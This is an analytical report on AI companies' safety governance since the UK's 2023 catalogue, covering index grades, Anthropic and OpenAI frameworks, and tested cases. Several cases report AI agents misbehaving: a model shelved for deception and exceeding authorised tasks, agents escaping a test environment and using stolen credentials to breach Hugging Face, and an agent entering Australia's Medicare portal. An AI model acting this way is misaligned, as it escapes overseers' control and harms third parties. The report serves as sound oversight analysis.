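The Future of Life Institute, which helped with the catalogue in 2023, has graded companies more recently in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, and this index does take their conduct into account. It came out in July 2026 and was still the latest edition at the start of December. It covers nine companies, including four of the seven that answered the UK government. It leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection because the institute mainly selects companies that have developed the most capable models.

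The table shows the four companies' grades for governance and accountability, along with those from two earlier editions, *AI Safety Index 2024* and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*.

| Company | 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C- |
| Meta | D- | D | D+ |

Of the other five companies in the summer 2026 edition, Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai each received an F. On the institute's scale, a B means a company has defined governance roles and accountability measures with minor gaps, and an F means it has no credible accountability framework.

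The institute's method differs from the Leverhulme review's. Its staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven independent experts then give each company a letter grade in each area, though not every expert grades every area. They grade against a general description of what each grade means, not against a government text. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades for each area, then averages the six areas.

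Governance therefore makes up a sixth of the overall score, seven times the share that accountability had in the Leverhulme review. A company with an A in every other area and an F for governance would average 3.33, a B+, on a scale where an A is worth 4.

But the Future of Life Institute uses "governance" to mean something quite different from what DSIT asked about. Three of its four governance indicators concern whistleblowing: how much of its whistleblowing policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated employees who raised concerns. DSIT had left whistleblowers out of the catalogue. The fourth indicator covers the company's legal structure, including whether it has a duty to anyone besides its shareholders.

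The index covers most of what DSIT did ask for, including clear responsibility for risks and independent oversight, under a different area, safety frameworks. Anthropic received a B- in that area, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, but risk governance is only one of its four indicators. The institute advised Google DeepMind to establish clear authority over decisions, appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit.

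The institute rated each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 features, such as anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, and gave 0 where it found no information. The averages were close, at 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google, 5.4 for OpenAI and 4.7 for Meta, but the companies' governance grades ranged from B to D+. According to the institute, the panel marked Meta down for suppressing dissent, including by enforcing an agreement that stopped a former director from criticising the company. The panel would probably have graded Meta higher if it had considered only the company's written policies.

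The institute also set a standard for culture, the catalogue's weakest subject. Ideally, an anonymous survey would show that at least 70% of staff feel able to raise safety concerns without fear, and there would be no credible case of retaliation in the past two years. The evidence it gave the panel included no such survey for any company. The panel had to rely mostly on public disputes, which may be less common at a company whose employees are too frightened to speak than at one whose employees complain openly. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, some panel members found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. The institute acknowledged that its method may undervalue safety culture and that it cannot independently verify what companies say.

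The institute has campaigned for a pause in training the largest models, so it is not a neutral observer. The outside experts assign the grades, but the institute chooses the indicators and prepares the evidence. In the information-sharing area, companies get credit for completing the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

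The index is also harder to check than the Leverhulme review. OpenAI's governance grade fell from C+ to C between December 2025 and July 2026, although the governance indicators stayed the same. The panel may have reacted to new evidence, such as OpenAI's dismissal of an executive who had opposed a planned feature for erotic content. OpenAI said it had fired her for sexual discrimination. The grade may also have changed because a new expert joined the panel, or because its members weighed the indicators differently. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

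## What later company frameworks did with the same requests

By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks, their standing policies on severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them. Six of the twelve companies had answered the UK government in 2023, and the only other company that answered, Inflection, is not on METR's list. METR found something on accountability in every framework, but it counted stated intentions to set up oversight, which don't show much about who can stop a release. DSIT's specific requests are a better test of the frameworks. Several companies became more definite about when they would stop, and Anthropic and OpenAI gave their directors more say over individual decisions. But Anthropic also withdrew its promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready.

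Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023. OpenAI has a voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, and a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* that describes how it meets its obligations under Californian and EU law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

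### Board approval

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the company's 2023 rule that the board approves every change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the company no longer has to publish a change before applying it. It may do both on the same day, as it did on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0, the biggest rewrite so far.

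In October 2024, the board also lost its power to approve the tests that decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for board approval to be practical. That is a fair point, but staff can now replace a test they consider too cautious without a board vote.

In 2026 Anthropic's directors gained some say over individual decisions, which DSIT had not asked for. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which sets out the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report and then inform the board and the trust. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

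Under OpenAI's framework of December 2023, the chief executive made the decisions and the board could reverse them. That power is useful only if the directors hear about a decision in time. In May 2024 OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee of the board. The committee oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, prepared for the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

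OpenAI's directors have less control over the text of the Frontier Governance Framework. The company's lawyers oversee updates and present material ones to the committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight". This falls short of DSIT's suggestion that the board sign off the policy. OpenAI has up to 30 days after a material update to publish its reasons.

### A named person

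In 2023 Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer but did not say who was accountable for a release. It expanded the officer's duties in October 2024. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models, and makes the "ultimate determination" on each risk assessment jointly with the chief executive. This is close to DSIT's request for a named individual responsible for each key decision, although Anthropic does not explain what happens if the two disagree.

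The officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, oversees the resources for carrying it out, reviews major contracts and receives reports of breaches. It helps to have one person who knows the whole policy, but that person may have to judge complaints about decisions they approved.

OpenAI moved in the other direction. Its first framework made the chief executive responsible for decisions, whereas the Frontier Governance Framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for compliance with the EU's code of practice. A regulator needs to know which company is responsible, but that does not identify the person who approved a release. OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for that information.

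### Separated roles

OpenAI's February 2025 update describes a fairly clear division of work. A preparedness team measured dangerous capabilities, a Safety Advisory Group drawn from different parts of the company reviewed the results and made recommendations, and the leadership decided. With the board committee above them, this arrangement resembles the three lines of defence that Schuett recommended, but without the internal auditors. Like Google DeepMind's council in 2023, the advisory group could only recommend.

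Whether this division has survived is in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). DSIT had asked companies to tell governments regularly which teams were involved in managing risk. A current public description of those teams would make such a dispute much easier to settle.

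At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. Anthropic promises to send the colleagues' criticisms to the board and the trust with the report. Directors would then see objections that executives might have preferred to leave out. Such omissions were one of Schuett's main worries about boards. Anthropic does not promise that the experts who assess a model will report to someone other than the executive who wants to release it.

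### Reports from staff

DSIT did not ask for protection for whistleblowers, but Anthropic has developed its staff reporting channel more than almost any other part of its governance. In 2023 the channel was only a plan, due when the company reached ASL-3. Under version 3.4:

- staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously or by name;
- they can choose between recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer;
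- if the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient sits on the board;
- the board receives an update on reports every quarter, whether or not the company has substantiated them;
- Anthropic promises to protect reporters from retaliation.

Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. In March 2026 it published an updated reporting policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help people who are worried but not sure enough to accuse anyone.

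The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) pointed out, however, that the channel's published policy covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Anthropic handles illegal conduct and other wrongdoing under policies it had not published. An employee who thinks the scaling policy itself is too weak has no breach to report, but could use the company's general forum for safety concerns, which Anthropic (2026) describes on its Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices.

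OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists "employee escalation" among the ways the company may learn of a safety incident, and does not mention anonymity or retaliation. OpenAI covers whistleblowing in a separate policy, which the Future of Life Institute rated almost as highly as Anthropic's.

### External verification

Version 3.4 contains the check DSIT had in mind. About once a year, Anthropic will commission a third party to assess whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the right people had approved a Risk Report without assessing the report's quality.

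Anthropic has a separate procedure for reviewing the substance. Outside experts receive a nearly unredacted Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it, and have 30 days to comment publicly on the report's reasoning, its conclusions and what the company removed from the public version. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers may also publish concerns about how Anthropic behaved during the review. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request a review and approve the reviewers. None of the seven companies described anything like this in 2023.

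But the review is compulsory only if the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions and the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. One way to reach that threshold is for AI to roughly double the pace of AI progress. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a day earlier Anthropic had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet it. The statements are compatible, but the policy does not make clear whether a company must have its next report reviewed if it has met the threshold but none of its models has crossed it. The trust could settle the matter by requesting a review.

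OpenAI committed itself to less. It "may" seek advice from outside experts, and its own legal and compliance staff check whether risk managers follow the framework. In practice it has gone further. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic, which he runs, had also begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI's assessors mainly examine technical work, but their protocols include discussions with employees, so they are much more likely to notice when staff ignore a procedure than someone who tests a model from outside.

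### Notice to government

DSIT had asked companies to inform government when a model met a risk threshold and again before deploying it. None of the eight governance measures in version 3.4 commits the company to this. Anthropic's public Risk Reports discuss whether it has crossed its thresholds, so a government can find out when everyone else does. If the company decides that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Publishing is more open than a private notice, but it may come too late for a government that wants to ask questions before a release.

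OpenAI promises to report incidents when the law requires it to, within the legal deadlines. It has also given governments access to some models by agreement, and the American and British AI safety institutes tested its o1 model in 2024. A government could learn more from this access than from a notice, but the access depends on agreements that are separate from both of OpenAI's frameworks.

### Commitments to pause

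In 2023 Anthropic was the only company with a finished policy on when it would stop. Two years later, METR found that all six companies' frameworks included conditions for halting deployment, and all but Amazon's included conditions for halting development.

Setting capability thresholds was a big change for some companies. Amazon, which had told the UK government that nobody could yet measure capabilities objectively, now has "Critical Capability Thresholds" for weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and automated AI research. Google DeepMind, which had been exploring risk categories, now has "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Microsoft sorts capabilities into four levels, from low to critical. It chose to describe them qualitatively for flexibility, but this makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model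 has reached a level.

In 2023, Meta gave no condition under which it would stop development. It now promises to stop if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. But it defines its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor's model already enabled the same attack, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it.

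OpenAI's first framework set fixed limits. The company scored each model's risk after applying safeguards, and could deploy only models that scored medium or lower and continue developing only those that scored high or lower. In the second version, which METR quotes, a model with high capabilities needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment, and one with critical capabilities also needs them during development. The rule still allows OpenAI to stop, but the decision now depends more on what its decision-makers consider sufficient.

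### Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. The commitment did not depend on what competitors did. Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic now distinguishes between what it will do on its own and what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

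It still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving highly capable models. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the catastrophic risks, in which case it must match their standard. Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless competitor. It also judges for itself which situation it is in, and the first promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

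In announcing the change, Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- It was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
- Governments had acted slowly, and politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
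- Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a RAND report that considered security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

Anthropic justified these changes by arguing that if a careful developer pauses and the others do not, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on leading models. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

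Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the companies' policies in 2023. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he later reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded such commitments were worthless. He asked why anyone else should make this commitment if Anthropic could not.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, offers a partial defence. One original goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, and a commitment could do that without being unbreakable, as long as falling short would be embarrassing. Anthropic says the policy did push it to build the filters against biological and chemical misuse that it needed for ASL-3.

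The argument about competition is serious, and METR had already discussed it in September 2023, when it suggested a narrow exception that a developer would have to disclose. Anthropic could have kept its promise and added such an exception. Instead it removed the general promise and kept some of the safeguards METR had attached to the exception. If Anthropic relies partly on competitors' behaviour to justify going ahead when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish how it compares with them and what it has done to encourage regulation. The critics are also right that the old promise mattered most in a close race, where the new policy contains no promise to delay. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen when it made the change.

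Anthropic can still pause if it chooses, and said so explicitly in version 3.1. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A voluntary pause may protect the public just as well while it lasts, but the company can end it without meeting any published condition.

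### Did the catalogue cause any of this?

Anthropic published its policy five weeks before the catalogue appeared, so the catalogue cannot have caused the company's original arrangements. These include board approval and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the closest matches to DSIT's requests. At most, the approaching summit may have affected the policy's timing.

OpenAI's case is harder to judge. It was already writing its framework when it answered the UK government in October 2023, and it published the result in December. The government's letter had asked for draft policies, which may have sped up the work. But Anthropic says its own policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones. Amodei describes how such influence might work. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies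 then become much more interested in it. He and Anthropic have an obvious interest in this account. OpenAI's response to the government, which rejected the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" for its own document, provides some independent support, since it shows the company clearly had the idea in mind. However, the UK government had also used "responsible capability scaling" as a heading.

Companies that credit influences on their frameworks mostly name sources other than "Emerging processes." OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework acknowledges METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies. Anthropic's Transparency Hub links the company's policy to the G7's code of conduct and to commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. DSIT also borrowed from METR, so a company's framework can resemble "Emerging processes" even if nobody who wrote the framework had read it.

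OpenAI's update of February 2025 is the best evidence for some British influence. The company said it was reporting on voluntary commitments "set forth at the AI Summits in Bletchley and Seoul", but it did not mention the catalogue, and DSIT had never called the 42 practices commitments. OpenAI may have meant the agreement on government testing from the summit's second day, and it may also have meant its White House promises. Its list of model reports published "since signing the voluntary commitments" included those on DALL·E 3 and GPT-4's vision capabilities, both of which came out before the Bletchley summit.

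Judging by the dates, the Seoul commitments probably influenced later companies more than "Emerging processes" did. METR's first survey, in August 2024, covered three policies. Sixteen companies had promised at Seoul to publish a policy, and by December 2025 there were twelve policies, including those of Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Laws then gave companies another reason to write them. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for legal compliance, and OpenAI schedules yearly assessments of its document based on the dates the Californian and EU rules took effect.

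METR's survey also allows a rough comparison between the six companies that DSIT had asked for policies and six it had not asked (Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA).

| Element in the framework | Asked by DSIT (of 6) | Not asked (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 6 | 3 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 6 | 3 |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 | 3 |
| Testing for a model's full capabilities | 6 | 1 |
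| Timing of evaluations | 6 | 3 |
| Security of model weights | 6 | 5 |
| Accountability | 6 | 6 |

The six companies DSIT had asked wrote fuller frameworks than the others. The request may have contributed, but these companies had also made the White House commitments and include the developers of the most advanced models, so they might well have written fuller frameworks anyway. The survey shows no difference between the two groups on accountability.

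Company and government files probably hold better evidence. Dated drafts of OpenAI's framework would show whether its governance section changed after the September letter or after the catalogue came out on 27 October. DSIT shared the catalogue with the companies before publication, and their replies would show whether any of them planned to act on it. Historians could also compare drafts of the Seoul commitments with the catalogue, since DSIT may have influenced companies indirectly through the later summit.

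If companies had worked from DSIT's catalogue, some of its more distinctive suggestions should also appear in their frameworks. One was to rehearse withdrawing a dangerous model and decide beforehand who must approve the withdrawal. Neither version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mentions such a rehearsal.

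## How company governance worked when it was tested

In seven documented cases, a real decision tested an arrangement that DSIT had asked for or that a company had described to the UK government. In one, OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive and had to take him back within a week. In another, Microsoft tried out an early GPT-4 on the public before the joint safety board had reviewed it. But in a third, OpenAI held back a new model in September 2026 because of its own safety tests. The evidence ranges from a company's own admission to anonymous sources, so some cases support firmer conclusions than others.

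### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

DSIT suggested that a company's board approve its scaling policy, which assumes that directors can overrule the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, three weeks after the catalogue came out, OpenAI's board went further and dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Few boards were better placed to do so, because OpenAI's board ran the non-profit that controlled the business, and its independent directors owned no shares.

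The directors announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

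In March 2024, OpenAI summarised an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale but did not publish the full findings. The lawyers found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, that the directors had acted within their discretion, and that his conduct had not required them to remove him. They also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products.

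Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, told The TED AI Show in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She said this made it basically impossible for directors to know how well those processes worked. Both accounts could be true, since directors can stop trusting what they hear about safety without thinking that any particular product is dangerous.

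The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the staff and Microsoft could make the company worthless in response. Many employees also had money at stake in a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors weakened their position by asking everyone to accept such a drastic decision without an explanation. They might well have kept the staff's support if they had only delayed one release for a stated safety reason. The case is therefore little evidence of whether a board can win an ordinary argument over a launch, but it does show that directors cannot count on being able to replace a popular chief executive. That power is supposed to make board approval meaningful.

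### GPT-4's first users in India

Microsoft bypassed the Deployment Safety Board, its joint body with OpenAI, about a year before the two companies described it to the UK government.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that Microsoft had begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022 (*OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, 2024). Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was still unreleased. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. He said the board learned of the tests from reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

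Microsoft at first denied this. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said that the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. The company later withdrew the denial and confirmed that small tests in India had included results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

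The admission makes the companies' earlier descriptions look incomplete. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) dates the joint board's processes to 2021, so they existed before the tests, whatever the board was called then. Microsoft told the UK government that models reaching a capability threshold were reviewed "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". It gave the launch of Bing Chat as an example, describing several rounds of red teaming before a limited preview, a gradual release, and a cap on conversation length to keep the chatbot from drifting. Microsoft did not mention the Indian tests in that example, and OpenAI did not mention them when it told the UK government what it had learned from the board's review of GPT-4.

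Microsoft could argue that its small trial of Bing in India was not a release, but DSIT counted small-scale use as a stage of deployment that may need its own safeguards. DSIT also advised companies to deploy models on a small scale first, so that they can notice harm before it grows, and by that standard a limited trial was sensible. But the people in the trial were members of the public, and a review that starts after they have started using the model comes too late to protect them.

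OpenAI's directors apparently learned of the tests by accident. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), an employee stopped one of the independent directors in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting and mentioned the breach. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, the company's president, had raised it in the meeting. Schuett had warned that part-time directors depend on what executives tell them, and this is a clear example.

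The evidence in this case is unusually good because Microsoft confirmed the central claim. It shows that one partner could skip the joint board, and no penalty for doing so became public. It does not show how often this happened, and the two companies may have followed the procedure every other time.

### The promised 20% of computing power

OpenAI told the UK government that it planned to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by June 2023 to aligning superintelligence. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team responsible, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

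Jeremy Kahn of Fortune then investigated the pledge in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024). About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that the team had never received close to 20%, and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors. These people were anonymous, and some may have resented how the team ended. But Leike, who was in a position to know, had made a similar complaint under his own name.

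In August 2024, Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. This is broader than what OpenAI had told the UK government, because such efforts can include work on today's products, such as training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. Altman also dropped the reference to June 2023. If he meant a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power, the new promise was much larger than the old one but harder to check. Training that makes a model safer often makes it a better product too, and OpenAI can decide whether to count that training as safety work.

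OpenAI very probably did not keep the promise as first written. Settling the question would require figures the company has not published, and because the four years it had allowed for the work had barely begun, it could in theory have supplied most of the compute later. But the Superalignment team no longer existed to use it, and nobody at OpenAI was responsible for making sure the work received its share. DSIT's suggestion of a named person for each key decision would have helped, because an outsider would at least have known whom to ask.

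### A release that OpenAI stopped

Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

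OpenAI gave up a planned launch and publicly gave a safety reason. This is close to what DSIT wanted when it asked companies to proceed only if the agreed safeguards were in place. Of the seven cases, this case is the best evidence that a company's internal checks can change a commercial decision. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that stricter requirements were slowing its releases more generally.

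The delay was fairly short, though, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company reported that the new model scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. In two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. OpenAI evidently did not require improvement in every test. That may be reasonable, but it makes it hard to say what standard GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to meet.

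OpenAI also made the decision at a time of intense public attention. In July it had revealed that a swarm of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. After that, releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been a serious commercial risk as well as a danger to the public.

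Some evidence suggests that OpenAI had been less careful before the breach. In a letter of 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote that two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, notes that the lawmakers took this from The New York Times, so it is a second-hand account of a private conversation. On the day of the letter, OpenAI announced that when it replayed the events of the Hugging Face breach, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This result is encouraging and suggests that the two employees were right to want better monitoring, but it is easier to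 build an alarm for a breach that has already happened.

The lawmakers wrote that OpenAI had already paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. They asked the company to continue the pause until independent oversight was in place, but could not require it to do so. The pause was OpenAI's own decision, which it could reverse.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

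DSIT asked companies to report security and safety incidents to government, including near-misses, and to report signs of more severe risks as soon as possible. An agent that enters a government health system without permission seems well within that description, even if it does little damage. The delay of about three months would be hard to defend as "as soon as possible" if OpenAI knew about the breach for most of that time. If it discovered the breach only in September, the main failure was in monitoring, and a faster reporting procedure would have made no difference. DSIT's suggested contents for an incident report include when the incident began and ended but omit when the company noticed it, which would show whether reporting or monitoring had failed.

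The case also exposes a gap in the catalogue. DSIT did not say whether a company should tell its own government, the government of the country where the harm occurred, or both. In this case the Australian government was itself the victim and had patients to consider.

OpenAI was quicker to disclose the Hugging Face breach, but its disclosure to lawmakers was incomplete. Casar, the Texas Democrat who led the October letter, had asked the company about the breach in August and wrote again after receiving its reply. He complained that OpenAI had not explained which credentials and data its models had kept or where they had gone. This information is close to what DSIT requested about the parties affected and the harm done. Casar also asked whether OpenAI would commit to guardrails that guaranteed against a repeat, which no company could honestly promise with current technology.

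OpenAI also declined to hand over its logs of the breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). A company may have good reasons to keep logs private, since they can contain other people's data and methods that an attacker could copy, but OpenAI could have offered to show them to lawmakers in confidence. It instead described its work towards shutting down its systems automatically. DSIT had advised companies to decide in advance who can approve withdrawing a model. An automatic shutdown would avoid waiting for that person when an agent is moving through somebody else's network at night, though someone must still decide what triggers the shutdown and who can turn the system back on.

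By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. DSIT had said only that companies could make high-level details of incidents public, so OpenAI was more open than it had been asked to be, though publishing a list does not replace telling the victim promptly.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

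If Anthropic underestimates how fast it is moving, it may apply the stricter rules in its safety policy too late. In this case, an outside organisation looked at the evidence and publicly disagreed with the company.

However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers. DSIT had anticipated a similar problem with outside testers of models. It said testers should be able to discuss their results, but accepted restrictions on proprietary information, information that could cause substantial harm if it spread, and information that would damage competition in the market. Anthropic's reason is plausible on safety grounds, because a method that speeds up one company's research would probably speed up everyone's. Such a method would also be worth a great deal of money to Anthropic's competitors. Both considerations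 favoured redaction, so a reader cannot tell which one decided a particular case.

METR at least told readers that the missing material was important, so they can judge how far to trust the published argument. They have to rely on METR's judgement for the rest. That is better than relying on Anthropic's alone, provided METR can risk displeasing a company whose cooperation it needs for the next assessment.

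Five days later Anthropic said that it had met its policy's threshold for automated AI research. It is unclear whether METR influenced that decision. Anthropic said that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. It may have decided before METR published its findings, or those findings may have influenced it while the work was under way.

The assessment also covered only part of what DSIT meant by verification. METR measured how fast Anthropic's research was going and examined what the company had said about it. METR did not check whether the right people had approved the company's decisions in the right order. Auditors could check this without publishing anything useful to a competitor, so redactions would be less of a problem.

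### Three dismissed safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang, who had earlier led a team at AISI, co-led work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

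DSIT wanted reporting procedures that staff understand and that companies enforce consistently. It also told companies to guard against insiders who misuse their access. The two requests conflict in this case because the researchers' jobs included talking to outsiders about sensitive matters.

OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations, but did not disclose what they were. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face breach, and said publicly that they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt,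 then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group. It suspected a leak of model designs, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026). The same article reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, which would give the company reason to take leaks seriously.

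The researchers replied on 8 October with an open letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied that they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders, or that they were the source of a press report about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They argued that such a leak would have undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits for those designs.

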